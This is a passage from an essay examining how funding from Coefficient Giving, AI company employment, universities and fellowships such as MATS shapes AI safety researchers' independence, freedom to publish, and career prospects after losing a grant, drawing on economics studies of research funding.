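The grant announcement lists evidence of such obstacles among the hoped-for results, so Coefficient knowingly funded work that might produce bad news. That is reassuring about the findings most relevant to safety. Criticism of Coefficient or its donors would be a harder test, which Resolution is too new to have faced.

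Irving has been outspoken since he left AISI. In a June 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he argued that governments should slow the race towards superintelligence now. A serving official would have found this awkward to say in public. But Irving hasn't complained that AISI silenced him, and he may have changed his mind as AI advanced.

Part of the base grant is for Resolution to pass on to other researchers. This gives them another place to apply, where different people judge their work, so a researcher whom Coefficient has rejected might succeed there. But Coefficient supplies all of the money, so Resolution isn't a fully separate source, and researchers who fear offending Coefficient may feel no safer.

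### What universities add

Universities can offer a researcher a career among people who don't share her assumptions, which even a very generous nonprofit grant can't. Transformer argues that AI safety researchers built their own system of training, funding and publishing because universities were slow and sceptical, and that they gave up outside scrutiny and public trust in the process.

The system is close-knit. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was head of safety at the US government's centre when the article appeared and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Many researchers in the Bay Area share offices, friends and homes with people at AI companies. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, so the article is itself mild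 evidence that grantees can criticise the funder's circle.

In a community like this, researchers may adopt a funder's views without feeling any pressure. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers it misguided that so many people have become interested in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He attributes this interest to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He may be wrong about the science, and Transformer does not test his explanation. But a professor whose colleagues work on other subjects is more likely to hear the objection than a researcher surrounded by fellow enthusiasts.

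Researchers often say they avoid academic review because conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which is a long time in AI. This is a fair complaint, especially from someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years. Krueger had also heard weaker reasons, including that people were busy, didn't know how to write academic papers, or already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

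Peer review in machine learning has serious problems of its own. Overworked academics sometimes use ChatGPT to write their reviews, and important papers have often circulated online long before a conference accepts them. Review also comes too late to catch self-censorship.

Funding also influences what academics study. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why university researchers had taken up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Philanthropists also helped build academic AI safety from early on. Open Philanthropy gave more than $5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Transformer reports that Coefficient's grants since January 2024 for work on advanced AI have gone to universities as well as nonprofits and individuals.

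Still, a university can reduce a funder's influence over researchers by paying their salaries separately from their grants. Suppose a lecturer and a nonprofit researcher both lose grants from Coefficient after criticising the organisation. The lecturer may lose two assistants and her computing budget, but she keeps her job and can apply to a research council while she teaches. The nonprofit researcher may have only a few months of pay left. This protection is strongest for tenured professors and much weaker for doctoral students and postdocs, whose salaries often come from the grant.

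Transformer adds that a large majority of Americans trust scientists to act in the public's interest. That trust might partly extend to safety researchers at universities, although people may not distinguish a tenured critic from a professor whose laboratory depends on an AI company. A legislator deciding how far to believe an evaluation would find it more useful to know that someone with no stake in the field had checked it. Nonprofits could arrange this without moving to a campus by paying outside academics to review their most important findings and publishing the reviews. These reviewers would be slower than experts within AI safety and would sometimes misunderstand the work, but few of them would need grants from Coefficient, as most of those experts do.

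## Jobs at AI companies as the alternative

Many technical researchers who lost a grant from Coefficient would go to an AI company rather than a university or a government institute. The companies pay far more than either, and their safety staff can work on models that are still in training.

### Pay and access

Four recent job adverts give an idea of the pay: OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight* and *Researcher, Alignment Science*, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and, for comparison, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*.

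| Job | Base salary | Shares in the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety oversight (senior) | $380,000–500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, alignment science | $250,000–445,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–500,000 | Yes |
| METR, research | $250,000–450,000 | No, because METR is a nonprofit |

METR hires from the same pool as the AI companies and promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" in its *Careers*. But it can't match the shares that companies offer, which can be worth more than the salary. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a hiring war in 2025 pushed total pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Few safety researchers get anything like that, but Barnes, METR's founder, has written that "skyrocketing" company pay makes it harder for METR to grow. Most grant-funded groups probably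 pay much less than METR, so their staff would usually get a large pay rise by moving to a company.

Access may matter more than money. A safety researcher at OpenAI can try a method on the company's own models and, if it works, help build it into the training of the next one. Anthropic's alignment team examines models before release. Outsiders can do such work only if a company gives them access. Even METR relies on the companies it evaluates for access and free computing.

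In exchange, staff give up some freedom to choose their topics. Anthropic tells applicants that its researchers work as one team on "just a few large-scale research efforts", and it prefers people who like fast group projects to those who like long solo ones. A researcher with an unusual idea may have less freedom to pursue it at a company than on a foundation grant, even if nobody at the company dislikes the idea.

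### How shares affect what people say

Staff who own shares lose money if the company's value falls. This incentive probably has little effect on any single article, since one article rarely moves the value of a huge company. It could have more effect on their views about regulation that might shrink the whole industry.

Vesting is a more direct source of pressure. Employees earn their shares gradually, and usually lose the unvested ones if they leave or the company fires them. Suppose a researcher has $800,000 in unvested shares and thinks there is a 5% chance that a critical article would get her fired. Her expected loss from publishing is 0.05 × $800,000 = $40,000, on top of any lost salary. A grantee with the same fear would risk only her salary while she looked for other work. (She usually holds no shares in AI companies, although the donor behind her grant may.)

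Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and pointed out that he no longer gained from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares makes his warning more credible, though he still owned some in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared the race would force it to.

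In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then dropped the clause and released former staff from it. OpenAI's clause was much more clearly a threat than a silence clause in a new grant would be, because the staff had already earned the shares.

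### Approval before publication

The big AI companies don't seem to publish their full rules for approving papers, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks and former employees. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research (summarised in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. According to the blogger Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that the changes help researchers by telling them early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

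A rule like this seems designed to protect commercial secrets, which a company has good reason to keep, but security researchers had trouble publishing too. In *Career Update*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) explains that he left DeepMind after seven years because its leaders did not share his belief that research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default. He had kept publishing only by forcing his papers through "regardless of what the rules say". Judging his freedom by the number of papers he published would therefore overestimate it.

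Company reviewers can also change a paper's content. In a 2020 Reuters story, Dave and Dastin compared drafts by Google researchers with the published versions. One draft included a warning that content recommendation systems could lead to "political polarization", while the published version had language about promoting accurate information and fairness instead. A source said that reviewers of another paper had asked its authors to soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. These cases are old, but they are unusually good evidence because readers can see what changed. Nobody seems to have found similar edits by Coefficient, which is somewhat reassuring for grantees, although self-censorship would leave no draft to compare.

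People with enough bargaining power can negotiate better rules. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that he and the company agreed before he joined that he needs approval only for writing about his work there. He can publish anything else, including on AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He planned to keep the communications staff informed and expected some social pressure to remain. If he ended up unable to write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

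Carlini also got assurances about publication from Anthropic, his next employer, but admitted that this was special treatment that others might not get. A junior researcher would probably get the standard rules. Since January 2026, California law has protected some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but it doesn't give them a right to publish their research.

### Policy and economics at OpenAI

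Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there. In his last role, he advised its executives on whether the company and the world were ready for AI that matches human abilities. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he writes that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about because the company had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the limits had "become too much" for him.

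He also left because he wanted to be less biased and thought people often dismissed warnings from inside the industry as hype. He still recommended OpenAI to most people who could get a job there, and he thought policy research was more likely than safety or security research to be better done outside. His departure is therefore good evidence that the rules were a burden on him, but not that they would be for everyone.

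OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his next project. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or make him look less independent. A company can still influence researchers who leave if it funds their later work.

OpenAI's economists later made a more serious complaint. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reprints the opening of the story. The sources said the change had contributed to at least two departures, including that of Tom Cunningham, who left in September after concluding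 that it was hard to publish high-quality work. In a parting message he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. In a statement quoted by the news digest Briefly, it described the team's analysis as rigorous and as covering both AI's benefits and its disruptive effects on society. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, should also "build the solutions".

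Kwon's view is reasonable for a company, but it could easily discourage an economist, who may never finish a paper on job losses if she thinks it needs a solution attached. She might also worry about who is in charge. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the team's head reported to Chris Lehane, who ran global affairs and had made his name in political damage control.

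The complaint is still hard to judge because Cunningham declined to comment and outsiders can't read the papers OpenAI never released, some of which might have been weak. But it is probably at least partly right, since four people gave similar accounts and OpenAI has an interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs. A philanthropic funder would usually have much less to lose from the same finding.

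### Staff who push back

AI companies struggle to replace their best researchers, which gives those researchers bargaining power that few grantees have. In June 2026, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reported that Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind modern language models, was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was going to Anthropic. Because rivals are so keen to hire such people, their employers can't demand much of them.

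Some researchers use this power to influence their company's politics. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also claim to have helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California.

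An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's policies depended on how fast its technology was advancing. Executives were also under pressure from a political backlash and a series of safety incidents, so the researchers may have had less influence than they think. Their influence matters less here than the fact that people criticised their employer in public and kept their jobs.

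Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes how Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon after Coxon resigned from the company. Several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns. Hubinger was backing a critic of his own employer, which is a harder test of independence than the criticism of AI companies on Muehlhauser's list.

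But Hubinger is a senior researcher whom any rival would probably hire. Policy analysts and economists are easier to replace, and the two OpenAI cases concern those fields. Companies also seem to control evidence more tightly than opinions. An employee may be allowed to say that AI could kill everyone but not to publish the test results that made her think so.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. That may be true, since a company has to stop people leaking dangerous secrets. Colleagues who don't know the details could still become more cautious.

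### Moves between companies, METR and funders

Job moves are also evidence of what researchers prefer. Cunningham went from OpenAI to METR. In September 2026, Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind announced that they were joining or had joined METR.

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety. He is pessimistic about slowing the race while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He doesn't complain that Anthropic censored him. Engels moved after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Of the three, only Cunningham is reported to have left mainly over publication,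 and that report relies on anonymous sources.

METR is also very different from a typical Coefficient grantee. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, Britain's AI Security Institute and funds run by Longview. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from staff at the leading ones. (Barnes had earlier described a looser rule that let some of those staff donate.) With so many donors, METR should survive losing one much more easily than Resolution could survive losing Coefficient.

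These moves suggest that some people would rather work at a nonprofit that pays well and has many donors than at an AI company, but they don't show that anyone would choose a one-year grant from a dominant funder over a job at an AI company.

Other researchers have made the opposite choice. Carlini's case is especially useful because he listed his options. When he left DeepMind, he could have started a security nonprofit, which several funders were interested in supporting, and he briefly considered a university post. He chose Anthropic, at first for a year, because he thought he could do the most good by influencing models before their release and that he was better at technical work than at advising people. He could also quit a company after two months without hurting anyone, whereas a nonprofit would have needed two or three years of his time.

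Carlini left one company over freedom to publish. But he spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic and decided that they shared his views on publishing security research. The differences between the two companies mattered more to him than the difference between a company and a nonprofit.

Carlsmith left the largest funder for Anthropic, mainly because he wanted to help design the character of its model, Claude. He wasn't sure this was right. He worried that Anthropic already employed too many of the people who care about AI safety, which might make them think alike and become less willing to criticise it. He also knew that his shares could affect his judgement, so he planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave.

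These people are a selected sample. Researchers who move are more likely to explain themselves than those who stay, and those who would mind company rules most may never have joined. Axios points out that before Coxon, most people who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares, so they could afford to leave. Some who leave also say very little. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but according to CNN (2026) he didn't say why he was leaving, so his letter fits almost any theory about the company.

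Such cases can be misleading. In an invented example, two companies each employ 200 safety researchers. At the first, 60 resent the publication rules and one in ten of those leaves. At the second, only 12 resent the rules, but half of them leave. Each company loses six people, who write six angry letters, although resentment is five times as common at the first.

### The price of freedom to publish

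The economist Scott Stern avoided part of this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by asking biologists about all their job offers, including those they had turned down.

He did this because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. If one simply compares people in different jobs, freedom can look free, or even as if it comes with a bonus. Stern compared offers made to the same person, so differences in ability between people dropped out. In simplified form, he estimated

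log(salary offered) = a + b × freedom to publish,

where a is different for each scientist and captures what employers think she is worth. If b is negative, employers who allow publication pay the same person less.

Stern found that jobs that let researchers publish paid roughly a quarter less than jobs that didn't. The result held when he looked only at jobs outside universities, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person. For a researcher who could earn $400,000 a year in a job without publication, a discount of this size would be about $100,000 a year.

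The adverts from AI companies don't show such a clear discount. The middle of METR's range is $350,000, about 18% below the middle of Anthropic's but almost the same as OpenAI's for alignment science. Researchers who choose METR probably give up more in shares than in salary. But the adverts may attract people of different ability, which is the problem Stern was trying to avoid. A fair test would need researchers who held offers from both METR and a company in the same month.

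Publishing also helps a biologist's career, so some of the discount Stern found may be an investment in a better job later. He didn't study freedom to criticise an employer, which is quite different from freedom to publish a paper about proteins.

If AI safety researchers are similar, though, funders have a financial reason not to interfere with their work. An organisation with 40 researchers that had to raise salaries from $300,000 to $400,000 to make up for strict publication rules would spend an extra $4 million a year. But this cost discourages only restrictions that applicants know about. A job offer doesn't mention a vague fear of offending the donor, so the funder may not have to pay higher salaries to make up for it.

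### When a boss should choose the research

Companies also control which topics their researchers work on, and the benefits of this sometimes outweigh the drawbacks. Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein examined the trade-off in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (2008). In their model, an idea has to pass through several stages before it becomes a product. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or pursue another interest that doesn't advance the idea.

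Let V be the value of reaching the next stage, w the scientist's basic pay and α the chance that she happens to prefer the practical approach. A university lets her choose, so its expected gain is

αpV − w.

A firm can order her to take the practical approach. If she dislikes it, obeying costs her z, and the firm has to raise her pay in advance to cover the chance of this. Its expected gain is

pV − w − (1 − α)z.

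Subtracting the first from the second gives (1 − α)(pV − z), so the firm does better only when pV is greater than z. Early on, V is small because the idea may still fail at many later stages, so it is better to leave scientists free. Near the end, V is large enough to justify paying them to follow instructions.

For example, let p be 0.5 and z be 20. If the next stage is worth 30, the practical approach has an expected value of 15, which is less than the 20 that a scientist who dislikes the approach loses by following it. If the next stage is worth 100, the expected value is 50 and the firm should take control.

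In AI safety, this favours giving researchers freedom when they work on speculative theory, such as Resolution's work on how minds function, and directing their work when they are turning a proven monitoring method into something that runs on every AI model. A foundation can also use either approach. When it ties a grant to detailed milestones, it acts like the firm in the model, which makes more sense for a nearly finished tool than for a new theory.

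The model doesn't cover findings that help the public but hurt the person in charge, which is an important gap for safety research. Suppose proof that a product is dangerous would benefit the public by 100 but hurt its maker by 30. The maker would prefer that the researcher work on something else, however likely she was to succeed. A philanthropic donor would probably want that proof, unless they owned a lot of the company. But if the researcher planned to investigate the donor, she might well have more freedom at the company.

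## Going without the grant

Many of the applicants a funder turns down would get another grant or take one of the jobs described above, so crediting the funder with everything its grantees produce overstates its effect.

In the earlier example, the grant was worth 80 more to the researcher than having nothing, but only 35 more than her next-best option if she had a 75% chance of another job. Treating "no grant from this funder" as "no funding at all" exaggerates the grant's value to her by

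p × (A − N),

or her chance of the job multiplied by how much better it is than having neither. That comes to 45 here, and 15 if her chance is 25%. The mistake is therefore biggest for researchers with good prospects, who are probably the grantees a funder is proudest of. The "no deal" in the non-worseness claim likewise means no deal with this funder, who may be one of several.

### Scientists who just missed a grant

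Funders pick scientists who would probably have done well anyway, so comparing funded scientists with unfunded ones doesn't show what the money did. A near-miss study avoids most of this problem by comparing applicants just above a funding cut-off with those just below it, because luck plays a large part in who ends up on which side. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, 59% of which would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers.

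In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied applications for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. The NIH doesn't always fund applications in order of their scores, so Jacob and Lefgren used which side of the cut-off an application fell on to predict who would get the money. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

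Their explanation is that scientists who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere. If so, the $1.7 million mostly replaced other funding. But a scientist who finds another grant may take it from someone else, so the study probably understates what the NIH adds to science as a whole. It also counted papers and citations, and a scientist could publish just as much while working on a topic she likes less.

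An average can also hide people who give up. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed junior scientists who applied for the same type of NIH grant between 1990 and 2005. It compared 561 who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly lost, and the two groups had looked alike beforehand. Narrowly losing raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points.

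Those who stayed published as many papers as the narrow winners, and in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners. The grants were worth $1.3 million on average, but the losers received only $0.27 million less from the NIH over five years, and after that the gap disappeared.

The losers still did better after Wang and colleagues adjusted for the possibility that weaker losers had left. They removed winners with many papers but few hits until both groups had lost the same share of people. They suspect that failure taught the losers something or made them try harder, though they couldn't observe either directly.

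Rejection may not have greatly reduced the number of important papers. Suppose 100 winners stay for every 87 losers, and each loser produces 21% more hits than each winner. The losers then produce 87 × 1.21 = 105 hits for every 100 from the winners. This calculation doesn't count the harm to those who left, although some of them may have continued doing research outside the NIH system.

A refusal may still make it harder to raise money later. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for British awards and found no significant difference in papers or citations, but the successful applicants later brought in much more research income. The study adjusted statistically for differences between applicants, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of applicants just above and below a funding cut-off.

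### When there is no second grant

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, come closest to separating the loss of one grant from the loss of all funding. They used tax records to follow staff in laboratories whose NIH grants were renewed but paid more than 30 days late, and compared them with staff in similar laboratories that the NIH paid on time.

In laboratories with only one of these grants, a delay raised the chance that a worker would have no job in the US by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. For graduate students and postdocs, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of the people who no longer had a US job seem to have left the country. In laboratories with several of these grants, delays had no effect on anyone's employment.

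Professors kept their jobs even when their only grant was late. So a researcher can be protected by a second grant or by an employer who pays her salary regardless. Staff at a nonprofit with one main funder usually have neither, so they are more like the postdocs. Delays of over 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, so leaving a renewal undecided for a couple of months may do much of the harm of refusing it.

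The collapse of the Soviet Union is a much more extreme case. State funding for science had almost vanished by 1993, when the financier George Soros gave $500 each, roughly a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists. Applicants needed at least three recent publications in approved journals, so *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) could compare those who just qualified with those who just fell short.

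The grants more than doubled the number of papers published by scientists near the cut-off. They also kept people in science, especially outside Moscow, where there were fewer other jobs and grants. Proportionally, $500 had a far larger effect on these scientists than $1.7 million had on those in Jacob and Lefgren's study.

A funder in Soros's position can fairly claim to have made a huge difference. It could also have demanded a great deal, because its grantees had so little to fall back on, but Soros asked for little. Applicants had to certify that they would spend most of the year on their own research project, and nobody could easily check whether they did.

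### When private money fills the gap

Researchers who replace a lost grant may have to accept different terms. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, studied about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. It compared people in narrow fields where federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40%, and later recovered, with people in fields that never had such a cut.

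| Outcome | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that attract it | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled, from about 0.2% a year |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down about 80%, also from about 0.2% a year |

The lost papers were mostly basic research and work that other scientists would have cited heavily. More than 40% of the patents that went to private companies went to the company that had funded the researcher, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance. Federal agencies usually let researchers do what they like with their results, while company contracts tend to claim broad rights over them.

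The rise in private funding is only weakly significant. The overall fall in publications stops being significant when the authors allow for similarities between researchers in the same department or field, but the fall in basic and highly cited papers remains significant. The cuts changed both how much money researchers had and where it came from, so it is hard to know how much each change mattered.

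A philanthropic funder has little reason to own its grantees' results, so in this respect it is more like the federal agencies than the companies. If Coefficient left AI safety and companies took over its grantees, the same people might do a similar amount of work but publish less of it. Counting the researchers who stayed in the field would miss this loss.

### Does this apply to AI safety?

AI safety has far fewer funders than American medicine, so losing a grant should do more damage there than the NIH studies suggest. The size of the grant also matters. Public estimates for 2025 give these averages for AI safety:

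| Funder | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 226 | $400M | $1.8M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 89 | $35M | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation | 27 | $10M | $370,000 |
| Manifund, an open grants platform | 234 | $6M | $26,000 |

Someone who needs $50,000 to work alone for six months might get it from two Manifund grants. An organisation that loses $5 million a year from Coefficient would need about thirteen average grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to replace it, which is about a seventh of everything that fund gave. Losing one grant can leave an organisation of that size with almost no funding.

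A refusal from one funder can also lower an applicant's chance of getting a grant from another. Some funders ask applicants where else they have applied and what happened, and a grantmaker may reasonably take a colleague's refusal as a bad sign.

Other differences make a refusal less damaging. Many technical researchers could get a well-paid job at an AI company, and a theorist, who needs no laboratory, can live on savings and keep working. Small funders often decide quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants mainly for AI safety, had a median response time of 29 days in 2022 and early 2023. It also accepted 37% of applications, compared with 12% for a European Starting Grant. Much more money is also available in 2026 than in 2025.

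Without the grant, a skilled engineer probably loses less pay than an NIH scientist would, but the loss to independent research may be greater because she is more likely to leave it. A policy analyst whom no AI company wants to hire could be much closer to the position of the Soviet scientists outside Moscow.

### What happened to people who lost AI safety funding

There is little direct evidence from AI safety, but some rejected projects do find other money. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund referred two applications, totaling $110,000, to private funders. Earlier, when the fund's parent charity hesitated over a $150,000 grant to the Center for Applied Rationality, a private donor paid instead. But someone at the fund liked these applications, so they are weak evidence of what happens after an ordinary rejection.

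*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is based on public information about what became of people the fund had supported. Sempere had no comparison group of rejected applicants, so he couldn't tell how much of the grantees' success was due to the money. He kept a more detailed version private, partly because people who had produced nothing might feel bad about a public evaluation.

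The biggest sudden loss came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its charitable Future Fund collapsed. According to *How FTX's collapse impacts AI*, FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. Anthropic had received $500 million of this, which left about $30 million for the others.

The collapse is an imperfect natural experiment because, although it had nothing to do with the quality of the grantees' work, other sources of funding shrank at the same time. Open Philanthropy temporarily paused most of its funding for work on humanity's long-run future, including AI safety, although it honoured existing commitments and still considered urgent requests. The Long-Term Future Fund also became more selective, and about 45% of its money that year came from Open Philanthropy.

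Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees who had lost their funding, without promising to fund them. It later reported recommending a total of $753,162 for individuals' career transitions. Some people evidently had to look for new work, but the figure doesn't show how many left AI safety or what happened to those who got nothing.

The effects of Good Ventures' exit were more mixed. Rethink Priorities could replace the money for only some of its work, so it lost one grant in one area and possibly all its funding in another.

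### The study nobody has done

Nobody seems to have published a near-miss study of AI safety grants, or a survey asking grantees what they would have done without the money. A survey would be cheap, but if the funder ran it, grantees would have a reason to say the grant was essential. It would be better for an outsider to ask all applicants about their plans before the decision, and then check what the rejected ones did.

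A near-miss study would need every application, the scores reviewers gave before the decision, and the cut-off. It would also have to follow successful and unsuccessful applicants for at least five years, recording their jobs, other grants, topics and public statements. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* lists, in fictionalised form, applications the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months, so the fund can already identify many of the people such a study would follow.

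Suppose 20% of grant winners leave the field, and narrowly missing a grant raises that rate by 12.6 percentage points, as it did for exits from the NIH system. A study would need about 190 people on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The fund made 327 grants in the sixteen months to April 2023, which at its acceptance rate implies roughly 870 applications. If a fifth of these were close to the cut-off, the study would need almost three years of applications.

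The fund became more selective in late 2022, and its new standard would have excluded 28% of its earlier grants. Researchers could also compare the people who received those grants with similar people who applied a few months later and got nothing. But FTX collapsed at about the same time, so the later applicants also had fewer other funders to apply to.

Tracking people would be difficult. Haining Wang studied papers rejected by a major machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews and scores, but could verify later citations for only about 70% of them. Rejected AI safety projects could be harder to track because they may never become papers.

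The results might not apply to Coefficient either. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants averaged about $40,000, and a person who misses out on one is in a very different position from an organisation that loses millions. Coefficient also finds most of its grants through its own research, which means many of the people it passes over never apply and are never scored.

Self-censorship would be even harder to measure this way. Somebody who narrowly misses a grant may apply again next year, so she has as much reason as the winner to avoid annoying the funder. If both keep quiet, the study would show no difference between them, and readers could wrongly conclude that there was no pressure. The study would also need a group of people who don't expect to want the funder's money. METR's staff might qualify, though people who choose to work there may have been more outspoken to begin with.

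## How the comparison changes over a career

A study of rejected applicants would also need to separate beginners from well-known researchers, because a rejection leaves the two groups with very different options. Irving, Benton and Engels could probably each have chosen between several AI companies, while someone who finished a training programme last month is in a much weaker position.

### Students and training fellows

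Many people enter AI safety through a fellowship, which pays them to spend a few months on a research project with an experienced mentor. One of the largest is MATS, which runs 12-week programmes in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows get $1,250 a week plus housing and meals. They can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and more than 80% of fellows get it.

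Almost all of this money comes from Coefficient. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash gifts totaling $20.9 million for 2025, of which Coefficient and Good Ventures gave about $20.0 million, or 96%. In 2024 Coefficient gave about 65% of $6.2 million. Its share may have been higher, because another $1.5 million came through MATS's former fiscal sponsor, and the list doesn't show who originally gave it.

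A MATS fellow lives mostly on Coefficient's money without ever applying to Coefficient, which protects her a little. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers based on rankings by the mentors' teams, so a Coefficient grantmaker probably won't know what any one fellow thinks. The fellow has more reason to worry about her mentor, whose recommendation she will need.

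MATS itself is much more exposed, and it could respond by choosing mentors whose work Coefficient likes. There is no public evidence that it does. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, compared the programme to an index fund that backs many approaches to AI safety in a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

AI companies now run fellowships too. Anthropic's pays $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. That is about three times the MATS stipend, though MATS also covers housing. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work at Anthropic full time. OpenAI (2026) has started a similar programme for outside researchers. Students on these fellowships don't rely on Coefficient for funding, but at Anthropic the mentors propose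 the projects, which have to fit the company's priorities.

Places are scarce. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, accepts about 3% of applicants, MATS accepted about 5% in summer 2026, and Kidd recalled a figure of about 2% for Anthropic. If the three decisions were independent, an average applicant to all three would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one place. Someone who has already won a fellowship has better odds, but she may still wait two to five months between the application deadline and the start of the next programme.

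Many fellows also have an unfinished degree to return to. About a fifth of those at MATS have not finished a bachelor's degree. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) quotes one early fellow who had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and another who was a postdoc in an unrelated subject and thought about alignment in their spare time.

### Looking for a first post

Most fellows seem to find work in the field. Kidd said that 80% of MATS's 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety and that about 98% were employed in some way. But his 80% includes independent researchers who live on grants from Coefficient or the Long-Term Future Fund and are still looking for secure work. The figure also covers only people who finished before 2025, according to a notice from MATS.

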